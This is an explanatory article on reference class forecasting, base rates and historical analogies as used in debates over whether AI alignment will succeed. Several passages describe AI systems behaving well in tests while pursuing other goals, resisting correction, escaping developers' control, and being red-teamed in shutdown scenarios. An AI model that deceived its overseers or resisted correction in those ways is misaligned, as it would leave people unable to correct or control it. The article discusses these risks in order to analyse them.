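# Reference Classes and Historical Analogies in Debates about AI Alignment

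## Why alignment's prospects are argued from history

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, including in situations they cannot check. No one knows whether this will be achieved for systems much more capable than people, and those who debate it often argue from history. Optimists cite technologies that engineers made safe by trial and error, such as the aeroplane, while pessimists cite projects that failed on their only attempt, such as space probes that broke down where nobody could repair them. Much of the disagreement is over which of these past cases are relevant to AI.

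Definitions of alignment differ slightly between authors. The glossary of Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda discussed by more than 100 participants from 13 countries, describes alignment as making AI meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values" and notes that current work tends to focus on behaviour. The difference between behaviour and goals matters because a system could behave well in every test while pursuing other goals, and a developer who saw only the tests could not tell.

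Alignment is also distinct from control. A misaligned system pursues objectives its developers did not intend. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that developers might still restrain such a system by other means, but adds that researchers dispute whether those means can ever suffice for highly capable systems. If alignment and these other measures both fail, the result could be what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

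Expert opinion on how likely this is varies greatly. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, an overview of the debate from 2026, gives some idea of the spread. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% that January. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. (The two numbers are not directly comparable, since extinction is only one way for things to go badly.)

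### The case nobody has observed

The systems in dispute are usually called artificial superintelligence, which Singapore's glossary defines as AI that can do any cognitive work at a level far beyond humans. Nobody has yet seen one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman still wrote of superintelligence as something to "look ahead to". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable it becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase.

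What researchers know about alignment therefore comes from weaker systems, and the results there have been fairly good. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, described a test in which researchers give one AI model a scenario to investigate, such as an imminent shutdown. That model tries to lure the model under test into misbehaving, and a separate model judges the transcript. By this measure, which Leike calls very imperfect but the best available, each new Claude model Anthropic released between May and November 2025 was better aligned than the one before. Yet Leike also wrote that researchers were still working "on easy mode", because people could read and understand what the models produced. Once people cannot, Leike expects that many current methods will no longer work the same way. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, made a similar argument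 in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), writing that overseeing a system should not be very hard while it is less clever than its overseers, but becomes difficult once it is cleverer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known pessimist in the field, argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) that patience will not fill the gap, because researchers can learn only from experiments they survive. They must experiment on AI too weak to kill them, then apply the lessons to AI that is strong enough to do so. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. Leike answers that nobody has to make the jump in one go. Developers need only build a model that is about as good as people at alignment research, and whose work people can still follow, then let it help with the next model. A commenter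 under Yudkowsky's essay suggested that the disagreement is one of degree, over how much of what researchers learn on weaker systems will transfer to stronger ones.

Neither position can be tested on a superintelligence in advance, so both camps look for historical precedents. The historian Adam Tooze distrusts this habit. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* (2026), he observes that people under uncertainty turn to history and tend to find a story that ends well, such as the West winning the Cold War or the powers managing the nuclear arms race. That seems right about much political commentary, but it fits only part of the alignment debate, because pessimists look for stories that end badly.

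### Terms for reasoning from past cases

Suppose a couple want to know how long their kitchen renovation will take. Their builder estimates one week to strip out the room, two for pipes and wiring, and two for cabinets and tiles, which adds up to five weeks. This is the inside view, a forecast based on the details and causes of the case at hand.

The couple could instead set the plan aside and ask how long other people's kitchens took. Say they find records of twenty similar kitchens in their town, and fourteen took more than eight weeks. The twenty kitchens are a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one that their outcomes inform a forecast of it. The base rate is the share of cases in the class that had a given outcome, here 14 out of 20, or 70%. If the couple start from that 70%, they are taking the outside view, which means forecasting from similar past cases.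 In this procedure, called reference class forecasting, they start from the recorded outcomes and only later consider the details of the new kitchen, for instance that the builder has already ordered the cabinets.

If the couple had no records, they might judge from a neighbour's kitchen, which took four months because the worktop arrived cracked twice. They would then be using an analogy, which rests on one or a few cases and on a looser similarity. If the neighbour ordered marble from abroad and the couple are buying laminate from a local shop, that difference is a disanalogy. It weakens the inference but does not remove it, since other things can arrive broken. A precedent is any past case that someone cites as evidence about a new one, whether it stands alone like the neighbour's kitchen or belongs to a class like the twenty.

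Other writers use some of these terms differently. *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats "outside view" and "reference class forecasting" as synonyms. It also warns that people use "inside view" and "outside view" for quite different contrasts, such as trusting one's own reasoning versus giving weight to what others think. Some have proposed dropping the terms for that reason.

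Kitchen renovations are easy to forecast from past cases because there are many of them, they take months rather than decades, and builders record the dates. There are no earlier superintelligences to use in the same way. People who want an outside view of alignment therefore have to widen the reference class until it has members (to "new technologies", say, or "hard research problems") or rely on analogies. Since a class can be widened in many ways, the other side can usually reply with a different class, an exchange nicknamed "reference class tennis".

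### What a precedent can be about

"Will alignment work out?" bundles together at least four questions, and people cite precedents for all of them, often without saying which one they have in mind:

- How hard is the technical problem?
- Can people correct their errors in time?
- Will companies and governments do what is needed?
- How fast will AI advance?

A historical precedent can inform one part of the alignment debate and not the others. For example, Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, uses Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb to examine why its makers kept working on something they thought could wipe out humanity. Tallarita thinks their reasons sound much like those of AI developers today, and concludes that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will very probably build it. The bomb's history is evidence about how people behave, but it has almost no bearing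 on how technically hard alignment is, because a bomb has no goals for its makers to get right.

People can draw opposite lessons from the atomic bomb, even about how institutions should act. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI, while people who want to restrain AI study the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. Gibbons finds the comparison useful on one point, the danger of leaving an enormous decision to a single person, whether a president with sole authority to launch nuclear weapons or the head of a company about to release a model. But the comparison fails when applied to the release, because no nuclear power has ever given the public a general-purpose capability that anyone can use and improve.

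Electrification in the United States ran from roughly 1880 to 1950. This is some evidence about how slowly a general-purpose technology spreads through an economy, but less about how fast the technology itself improves, and none about giving a system the right goals. To judge how hard the technical problem of alignment is, people more often compare it with past research efforts. One informal scale of difficulty runs from the steam engine through the Apollo programme to P versus NP, a famous problem in theoretical computer science.

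Separating the questions also explains how someone can think engineers could align AI and still be pessimistic about the outcome. Transformer reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks safe, aligned AI is possible but that companies will not produce it without regulation. A precedent in which engineers solved a comparable problem would not change his view that companies need regulation, and it probably should not.

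The questions about correction and speed are harder to separate. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left AI safety work believing that current strategies will be enough, wrote that alignment is easier than expected "because we can fail at it many times and still be OK". This claim depends on a view about speed, that progress is smooth and costly enough that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. If that view is wrong, every precedent about learning from failure is much weaker evidence about AI, even if it accurately describes bridges or aircraft.

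A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, divides the problem differently. It finds three open questions in the case for doom: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Aeroplanes and kitchens provide no evidence on the second question, so people who want a precedent for it have to look outside engineering.

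### Two stories about fixing mistakes

The Roots of Progress' *Developing a technology with safety in mind* recounts how the Wright brothers spent years learning to control gliders before they added a motor. They flew low over soft sand and sometimes worked the glider from the ground like a kite. Crashes still happened, and one killed a passenger. Over the following decades, engineers made commercial flying very safe step by step.

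In November 1982, engineers sent a software update to Viking 1, a NASA lander on Mars, to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so nobody could send a repair. Yudkowsky takes the loss as a warning to anyone who plans to fix a superintelligence after switching it on.

Both stories are about whether people can correct errors in time. A crash at Kitty Hawk could wreck a glider but leave the Wright brothers' workshop and notebooks intact, whereas the Viking error disabled the only channel through which engineers could send a fix. Neither story shows which kind of failure advanced AI will have, and their tellers at least partly acknowledge this. The Roots of Progress does not claim that the Wrights' pattern transfers directly to AI, and observes that the brothers were lucky that the dangers of flight were obvious. The dangers of X-rays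 were less obvious, and many early technicians who calibrated their machines with bare hands later lost those hands to amputation. Yudkowsky grants that losing a probe ends a mission but does not end humanity. NASA could still launch other probes, so Viking 1 shows an irreversible failure only at the scale of one machine, and applying the lesson to a whole civilisation requires a separate argument.

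### A surplus of candidates

Anyone who dislikes both stories can easily find other analogies. The Institute for Law & AI's literature review *AI is Like…* gives a non-exhaustive list of 55, sorted into five themes: what AI is (a brain, an alien, a black box), how it works (an evolutionary process, "autocomplete on steroids"), how people relate to it (as a tool, an animal, a slave), what they can use it for (a weapon, "the new electricity"), and its side effects (a pollutant, a driver of catastrophic risk).

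The figure of 55 overstates the number of precedents. The review uses "metaphor" and "analogy" more or less interchangeably, and most of its entries are descriptions, such as "autocomplete on steroids", that have no historical outcome to check. Only a few entries refer to history: nuclear weapons, electricity, fire, the internal combustion engine, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions. But each of these covers many cases. The nuclear entry, for example, includes the Manhattan Project, arms control treaties and reactor accidents, so someone who started with a conclusion could probably find a case to support it.

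The choice of comparison can shift people's opinions. The review cites a 2011 study in which participants who read about crime as a "beast" tended to recommend law-and-order responses, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. Most participants favored law and order under both descriptions, but the majority was smaller when crime was described as a virus. The study measured policy preferences about crime, though, and comparisons may affect forecasts of AI differently.

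The Institute for Law & AI holds that an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That view is sensible for a lawmaker choosing a frame, but it suits a forecaster less well, because developers will either align highly capable systems or fail to. Anyone who relied on a precedent that suggested the opposite outcome will have made a mistake, however apt the comparison seemed. To choose well among precedents, a forecaster needs to know when a past case is evidence about a problem nobody has faced before, and how far that evidence should move an estimate.

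## Why one event can belong to many reference classes

The couple planning a kitchen used twenty renovations in their town as their reference class and found that 70% ran past eight weeks. Their kitchen also belongs to other classes, such as jobs by the same builder, jobs in old houses and jobs that start just before Christmas, and the share of late finishes may differ in each. Nothing about the kitchen determines which class the couple should use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

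In 1866 the English logician John Venn wrote that everything has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. This causes little trouble when the classes are nested, as Englishmen are within humans and humans within animals. A forecaster can then move to narrower classes, whose members resemble the case more closely, and stop before there are too few members to give a stable figure. In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach turned this into a rule, which was to use the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics.

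Narrowing a reference class leaves fewer cases, which makes the estimated rate less precise. If a share p of n past cases had some outcome, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the underlying rate will usually lie within two standard errors of the share. For 14 late kitchens out of 20, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. With 2,000 kitchens and the same share, the range would shrink to 68–72%. If the couple keep only the kitchens their own builder worked on, they may have three left, which is too few for the formula to be of much use.

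*Multitudinous outside views*, a forecaster's essay from 2020, gives the example of predicting how long Kim Jong Un, the leader of North Korea, will live. One reference class is 37-year-old men in North Korea, where male life expectancy is 68. Another is Kim's family, in which a brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Dictators of small countries seem more relevant, and the most relevant class may be dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Muammar Gaddafi after he gave up his nuclear programme. But Kim is the only member of that class, so narrowing this far leaves no other cases on which to base a forecast.

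### One man, three risks

Reichenbach's rule gives no answer when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) illustrate this with the philosopher Renée Bolinger's version of a puzzle about a rodeo. A thousand people attended, but only ten paid. Ten of the attendees were boy scouts, and nine of the scouts paid. Three were Canadians, and two of the Canadians paid. Alfred, who attended, is both a Canadian and a former scout. The puzzle is how likely it is that he got in without paying.

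| Class | People | Did not pay | Risk for Alfred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the rodeo | 1,000 | 990 | 99% |
| Scouts | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Canadians | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Scouts and Canadians are both narrower than the whole crowd, so Reichenbach's rule favours them over it. It cannot choose between them, though, and the class of Canadian scouts has only Alfred in it. (The head counts contain a slip. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so somebody must be both, and that can only be Alfred. As printed, then, the numbers prove that he paid. The puzzle works if eleven people paid, and the first risk is still about 99%.)

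Venn gave a similar example, in which living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but benefits nine in ten people with tuberculosis, and an Englishman with tuberculosis must decide whether to go. Venn thought that in practice one would go by the tuberculosis statistic, because a man's lungs probably have more to do with his health than his birthplace does. But that judgment relies on knowledge about causes that the two statistics do not contain. Both statistics could be true whether nearly all English people with tuberculosis died in Madeira or nearly all recovered.

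The philosopher Wesley Salmon later proposed a stricter standard, that a proper reference class should be homogeneous, meaning that no further division would change the frequency. If scouts were homogeneous in this sense, Canadian scouts would pay as often as any others and Alfred's risk would be 10%. But Roth and Tolbert point out that the standard covers every possible way of dividing the class, and nobody can check them all with finite data.

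Still, some reference classes are clearly better than others. Roth and Tolbert retell an incident at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where a white woman handed the Black historian John Hope Franklin her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were, so she had apparently judged him by race. But every attendant wore a uniform, and Franklin, a member, did not. Clothing was a far better guide to who worked there and was just as easy to see.

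### Whether another meaning of probability helps

The problem may seem to come from treating a probability as a frequency in a group. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) reviews many interpretations of probability and separates "groupist" ones from "individualist" ones. An interpretation that begins with the individual might give Alfred a single probability.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that switching to another interpretation of probability does not avoid the reference class problem, because every major interpretation has its own version of it. The classical interpretation counts equally possible cases, so the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing about a ball in a bag could give red a chance of one half (red or not red) or one third (red, blue or green). On the logical interpretation, probability measures how strongly some evidence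 supports a claim, so it changes with the evidence one includes. The propensity interpretation treats probability as the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, so someone must decide whether the set-up is "a person attends a rodeo" or "a scout attends a rodeo".

Hájek accepted that some versions of these theories avoid the problem, but argued that they do so by giving too little guidance. The best example is the view that a probability is just a person's degree of belief. If a person's beliefs only have to be consistent with each other, one person can be 99% sure that Alfred sneaked in and another 10% sure, and neither has made a mistake. This view avoids having to choose a class, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to believe about Alfred.

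Defenders of personal probability can reply that they need not pick a class, because they take into account everything they know about Alfred at once. This is a fair description of the ideal, but it requires an opinion about how Canadian scouts behave, and there are no data on Canadian scouts apart from Alfred. Forming that opinion means deciding whether being a scout matters more than being Canadian, which is the original question. The same dispute has come up in medicine, where Jonathan Fuller proposed reading probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that this misses the real difficulty, since a doctor must still decide which objective considerations should count.

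Hájek's argument seems right for anyone who wants evidence to constrain their forecasts, but some classes may still be better than others. Hájek suggested treating all probabilities as conditional, so that 99% is correct given that Alfred attended, 10% is correct given that he was a scout, and no probability is correct without such a condition. The two numbers then no longer contradict each other. But Hájek conceded that someone who has to bet on Alfred still needs to know which one to use.

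### When a past frequency applies to a new case

Exchangeability is statisticians' term for the assumption that lets someone apply a frequency to a new case. The idea comes from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. In *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, Lindley and Novick (1979) define n cases with unknown outcomes X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ as exchangeable if the joint probability p(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) stays the same however one reorders the cases.

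For the kitchens, this means thinking it just as likely that the first fourteen will be late and the last six on time as that any other fourteen will be late. Knowing which kitchen is which makes no difference. The couple's own kitchen is exchangeable with the twenty if the same is true of all twenty-one. When that holds and n is large, the probability for the new case is simply the frequency among the old ones. (Twenty is not very large, so the couple should treat 70% as approximate.)

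Exchangeability is a judgment people make about a particular outcome. The same kitchens might be exchangeable in how long they take but not in what they cost, if some owners chose marble. Two identical sets of figures can also call for different judgments. Lindley and Novick describe 80 patients, half of whom received a treatment. Half of the treated patients recovered, compared with 40% of the others, so the treatment looks better. But among both men and women, the recovery rate was ten percentage points higher for untreated patients. The figures below produce this pattern.

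| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 recovered (60%) | 7 of 10 recovered (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 recovered (20%) | 9 of 30 recovered (30%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 recovered (50%) | 16 of 40 recovered (40%) |

The reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises because men recovered more often than women whether or not they were treated, and the treatment went mostly to men. Lindley and Novick suggest that the doctor may have distrusted the treatment and hesitated to give it to women. A new patient is therefore not exchangeable with the treated group as a whole, and should refuse the treatment even if nobody has recorded the patient's sex.

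Lindley and Novick then keep the figures and change the story. Treated and untreated patients become white and black varieties of a plant, recovery becomes a high yield, and men and women become tall and short plants. White plants yield more overall but less within each height group. Here a farmer should plant the white variety. The right choice probably differs because a patient's sex was fixed before anyone chose a treatment, whereas a plant's height comes after the choice of variety and may be part of how the white variety raises the yield. The figures alone can't distinguish the two cases, so the farmer and the patient also need to know what causes what.

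Any base rate in the alignment debate relies on the same assumption. Someone who finds that engineers made, say, 80% of past technologies acceptably safe and applies that number to AI is treating AI as exchangeable with those technologies in terms of safety. A critic who thinks AI differs in a way that affects safety, perhaps because it could resist correction, will reject the number no matter how many technologies the list includes.

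### Many predictions compared with one

A hospital may predict outcomes for thousands of patients rather than for Alfred alone, and the larger number helps with the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert consider the case where two statistical models make very different predictions and the evidence seems to support both.

Suppose a hospital has two models, A and B, which estimate each patient's chance of being readmitted within twelve weeks. The staff have checked both models on every reference class they could think of, such as diabetics or women over 70. In each class, each model's average prediction was close to the share of patients who came back. Yet for many patients, their predictions differ by more than a small margin, ε.

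The hospital can gather all the patients on whom the models differ by more than ε, split them by which model gives the lower number, and take the larger group. Suppose A's predictions for that group average 20% and B's average 40%. The staff then look up what share of these patients came back. A share of 38% would show that A was wrong about the group, 21% that B was wrong, and 30% that both were. No share can be close to both 20% and 40%, so at least one model must be wrong, and the staff can correct it by moving its predictions for the group towards the observed share.

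Each correction reduces the model's squared error, the average of (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the patient came back and 0 if not. The reduction is at least on the order of ε³. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the process must stop within roughly 1/ε³ rounds, and by then the models rarely disagree. In Roth and Tolbert's example, the two models end up within five percentage points of each other for 95% of patients. This takes about 800 rounds, which a modern computer can run in seconds, and about 34,000 data points. These estimates are rough because they leave out constant factors, but a large hospital system could plausibly collect that much data.

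The method cannot settle what to think about Alfred, because it needs many disputed cases whose outcomes can be checked. Learning that he paid would be strong evidence against the forecast of 99%, but it would hardly distinguish between 10% and 33%. It would also come too late for anyone who had to decide beforehand. Even in the hospital, the models may give different predictions for one patient in twenty, and a particular patient could be one of those.

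The question of whether developers will align the first superintelligence is more like Alfred's than the hospital's. Forecasters could make more progress on smaller questions that come up repeatedly, such as how often a safety method that works on one AI model also works on the next. For the first superintelligence, they have to decide which similarities matter, and they cannot do that with statistics alone.

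### What makes an analogy strong

A reference class with only one or two members amounts to an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form of an argument from analogy. Two cases are alike in some known respects, one has a further feature, and so the other probably has it too. Bad analogies fit this form as well as good ones, so philosophers have looked for a way to tell them apart.

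John Stuart Mill proposed judging an analogy by counting shared properties. If two things agree in nine of ten known properties, he reasoned, there is a 90% chance that they will agree in the next one. But there is no natural way to count properties. "Has an engine" and "burns fuel" could be one similarity or two. The person counting also has an interest in the result, since an advocate of the analogy will look for similarities and a critic for differences. And some similarities give no support for further inferences. The relation "same colour as" among swans has the same logical structure as "same length as" among line segments, but the fact that swans of one colour often gather in groups is no reason to think that line segments of equal length do.

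The philosopher Mary Hesse offered a better account in 1966, and drug testing is a good way to try it out. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds, similar in structure to morphine, as treatments for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made mice curl their tails into an S, an effect researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that it might also relieve pain, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it did. We can apply Hesse's account to the inference from dogs to people, as it stood before the drug was tested on people.

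Hesse first requires that the two cases resemble each other in observable ways. Dogs and people both react to injury, and morphine calms both. She also requires that, in the known case, the shared features be causally connected to the feature one wants to infer. Meperidine must relieve pain in dogs because of something about their nervous system that people share, not because of, say, an ingredient in the dogs' food. Finally, the two cases must have no known essential difference. If the human liver destroyed meperidine before it reached the brain, the analogy would fail, however alike dogs and people were in other ways.

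The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Hesse's conditions are too strict. Mathematicians use analogies successfully without any observable similarities. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, including its colour and crooked path, and predicted that metal points would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction to metal points. Hesse also never defined "essential", and what is essential depends on the conclusion. A difference between human and canine livers could be decisive in an argument about a painkiller but irrelevant to one about a splint for a broken leg.

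Paul Bartha's 2010 theory addresses this last problem by starting with the known case instead of the comparison. An analogy needs a prior association, a clear connection in the known case between the shared features and the feature to be inferred. It also needs potential for generalisation, meaning some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case and no critical difference that would break it.

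A researcher following Bartha would first explain why meperidine relieves pain in dogs. The drug enters the blood, reaches the brain and acts there as morphine does. The researcher can then check each step in people. Fur and tails play no part in these steps, so the researcher can ignore them, but a difference between dogs and people at any step could be critical. The association in the known case does not have to be causal. For a mathematical theorem, the association is the proof, so Bartha's theory covers the mathematical analogies that Hesse's excludes.

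In real drug tests, researchers don't know every attribute that could matter, so they can write down only part of the chain. They test on animals partly to catch reactions that no theory predicted. Success in dogs is therefore a good reason to test a drug cautiously in people, but not to sell it straight away. Bartha's defence of analogy is similarly modest. An analogy that meets his conditions makes a conclusion plausible enough to investigate, but it doesn't supply a probability, so a forecaster who wants one has to get it from somewhere else.

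### Which similarities count

Biologists have found microbes in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which gives some reason to think that there could be simple life on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this ancient climate was probably more favourable to life. Counting similarities would make the analogy seem stronger for present-day Mars, which is colder and therefore more like Antarctica. But the microbes live in Antarctica in spite of the cold, so this similarity doesn't strengthen the case for life on Mars today.

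A similarity therefore supports a precedent only if the shared feature helped cause the outcome, and a difference weakens it only if it removes such a feature or adds something that would prevent the outcome. Franklin's success shows an exception, since a shared feature can also be useful as a sign of a cause that nobody has identified yet. This is weaker evidence, because the new case may have the sign without the cause.

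People also choose reference classes with some idea of the causes in mind. *Multitudinous outside views* considers what Tesla's shares would cost in six months. The price had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year but was now $1,800, so the obvious class, the past year's prices, was useless. Someone who thinks of share prices as random walks would ignore past price levels and look at how much prices tend to move. The essay also suggests how the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky might choose a class for the effects of AI over the following decade. Hanson might choose supposedly game-changing technologies that had not yet attracted much investment, while Yudkowsky might choose the evolution of intelligence, speeded up to match recent progress in computing. Each choice depends on a view about what drives AI. The essay recommends consulting several such models, which raises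 the separate problem of how to weight them.

The philosopher John Norton goes further and doubts that any general theory of good analogies exists. Bartha (2020) explains in *Norton's material theory of analogy* that Norton thinks each analogy is supported by a particular fact that covers both cases. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the Moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and inferred that they were mountain tops. The inference was good because light and shadow work the same way on the Moon as on Earth. An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that this helps only when people already accept the fact, and in many analogies the fact is what they are trying to find out.

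Arguments about AI often have this difficulty. Viking 1 was expensive, complicated and far away, but its loss was permanent only because engineers could no longer send it a fix. The precedent is relevant to AI if a misaligned system would also cut off its developers' means of correcting it, even though the system would be in a data centre rather than on Mars. Most of the Wright brothers' crashes were survivable and easy to see, so anyone who cites them as a precedent needs reasons to expect the same of AI's failures. Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether to expect this, and they will have to look for reasons in how AI systems work.

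## Experiments on forecasting from past cases

Choosing a reference class takes judgment about causes, and people's judgment may be poor, so looking at past cases may not improve their forecasts. Psychologists and management researchers have tested whether it does, in studies of coursework, business deals and international politics. Past cases usually helped, but the gains were often modest, and in some experiments they disappeared.

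### Forecasting from the plan alone

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, people's tendency to trust that their own project will go to plan even though they know most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) measured it in everyday tasks. They telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing their theses and asked each for three completion dates: a best guess, one if everything went as well as possible, and one if everything went as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived.

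The students' best guess was 33.9 days on average, but they took 55.5. These averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the real delay was longer. Fewer than a third finished within their best guess, and just under half finished by the date they had predicted if everything went badly.

Although the students predicted their completion times poorly, their forecasts were a good guide to the order in which they would finish. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77, so students who expected to take longer than their classmates generally did.

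A later experiment by the same researchers, described in Yudkowsky's essay *Planning Fallacy* (2007), tested whether planning in more detail makes people more optimistic. One group described exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping, and on average expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group only gave a date, which averaged four days before Christmas. Both groups finished three days before Christmas.

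This experiment is better evidence that detailed plans can mislead forecasters than that past cases help them, though people often cite it in favour of the outside view. Neither group had to think about earlier Christmases. The people who just named a date were also off by only a day, so thinking about past cases could not have improved their forecasts much.

Considering a task in detail does not always make forecasts worse. *Backward planning*, a paper on predicting completion times, reports mixed results for breaking a task into parts before estimating how long it will take. Kruger and Evans found that this reduced the error, while other researchers found that similar techniques had no effect. It seems to work less well when the parts are few or easy, or when the task is far in the future.

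Yudkowsky's essay also describes a study in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they had usually finished one day before the deadline. The students didn't use their own record, which would have given an almost perfect forecast.

### Forecasting from one's own record

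To find out what happens when people do use their record, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour. Half had one week to do it and half had two, and the computer secretly logged when they finished. The researchers randomly split the students into three groups. One group only predicted when they would finish. The second group began by recalling how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments, and were told to keep this in mind. The third group did the same, then worked out the date they would finish if they kept to their usual habits, and described a plausible way that could happen.

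| | Prediction only | Recalled past work | Recalled it and linked it to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 5.5 days | 5.3 days | 7.0 days |
| Actual time | 6.8 days | 6.3 days | 7.0 days |
| Finished by predicted time | 29% | 38% | 60% |
| Average size of error | 1.8 days | 2.0 days | 1.9 days |

Students in the second group reported that they typically finished about a day before a deadline, but still predicted they would finish this assignment much sooner. Only the group that connected its past record to the new assignment stopped being too optimistic.

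The last row of the table shows that linking the past to the present removed the bias, but individual predictions were as inaccurate as before. If one student finishes two days later than predicted and another two days earlier, the average bias is zero, but both predictions are wrong by two days. Such predictions would be fine for a tutor who wants to know when a typical student will finish, but would not help a student who wants to know when they themselves will finish.

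Yudkowsky's essay recommends asking how long similar projects took and ignoring anything special about the new one. The tutorial experiment is a counterexample. Students usually finished their assignments about a day before the deadline, but they finished the tutorial roughly three days early if they had one week and five days early if they had two. As Buehler and colleagues point out, a forecast based only on past assignments would have been far too pessimistic. Perhaps an hour's tutorial is easier to fit in than most coursework. The typical result didn't carry over even though the students had many past cases that looked very similar and the outcome was only days away.

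Outsiders' forecasts were not reliably better either. In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when the students in the tutorial study would finish. The observers made more use of the students' past records than the students had, but they overestimated how long the work would take.

People ignore their own record partly because they have excuses for it. Students who had finished the tutorial late tended to blame something temporary and specific to that task, which gave them little reason to expect to be late again. When other students thought aloud while making predictions, only 7% of their remarks were about the past.

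More recent work has repeated the basic finding, though less consistently. Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, first ran two studies with 322 people, who on average knew that they finished projects slightly later than they predicted. Knowing this did not make them less optimistic about their current project. In four further studies, Friesdorf had 1,425 people use reference class forecasting based on their own past projects, and their predictions became less biased in three of the four. This is decent support, but the method did not reduce bias in one study even with familiar personal projects, and Buehler supervised the research, so it is not a fully independent check.

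### A few remembered cases or a whole class

The best-known example of the outside view comes from Kahneman's own work, with figures given in *The outside view*, an online chapter on forecasting. While helping to write a textbook and curriculum on judgment and decision-making, Kahneman asked everyone on the team to write down how long a draft would take. All the answers fell between 18 and 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated this team slightly below average. Kahneman's team finished after eight years, and nobody ever used the book.

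Kahneman and the strategy researcher Dan Lovallo told this story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), which contrasts the inside view with the outside view. It shows clearly how someone can know about past cases and not use them, since the expert had given an estimate in the same range as everyone else's moments before. It is much weaker evidence that the outside view is accurate. The expert relied on memory for an unknown number of teams, there was no comparison group, and one project finishing in eight years could have been luck. We might never have heard of the episode if the team had finished in three years.

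A story about a single case can often override a base rate, even when people have been shown both. The same chapter describes a 2004 experiment by Freymuth and Ronan in which people chose between treatments for an invented disease after seeing each treatment's success rate and a story about one patient. When a treatment that worked 90% of the time came with a story of success, 90% of people chose it, compared with 39% when the story was of failure. When a treatment worked 30% of the time, 78% chose it after a story of success and 7% after a story of failure.

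Instead of avoiding analogies altogether, forecasters can choose them more systematically. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Some experts used their unaided judgment. Others listed analogous conflicts, rated how similar each was to the new conflict, and matched each past outcome to a possible outcome of the new one. An administrator then turned these answers into a forecast, so the experts could not drop an analogy that contradicted the forecast they preferred.

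Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time. They were right 60% of the time when the expert thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Letting experts work together did not help.

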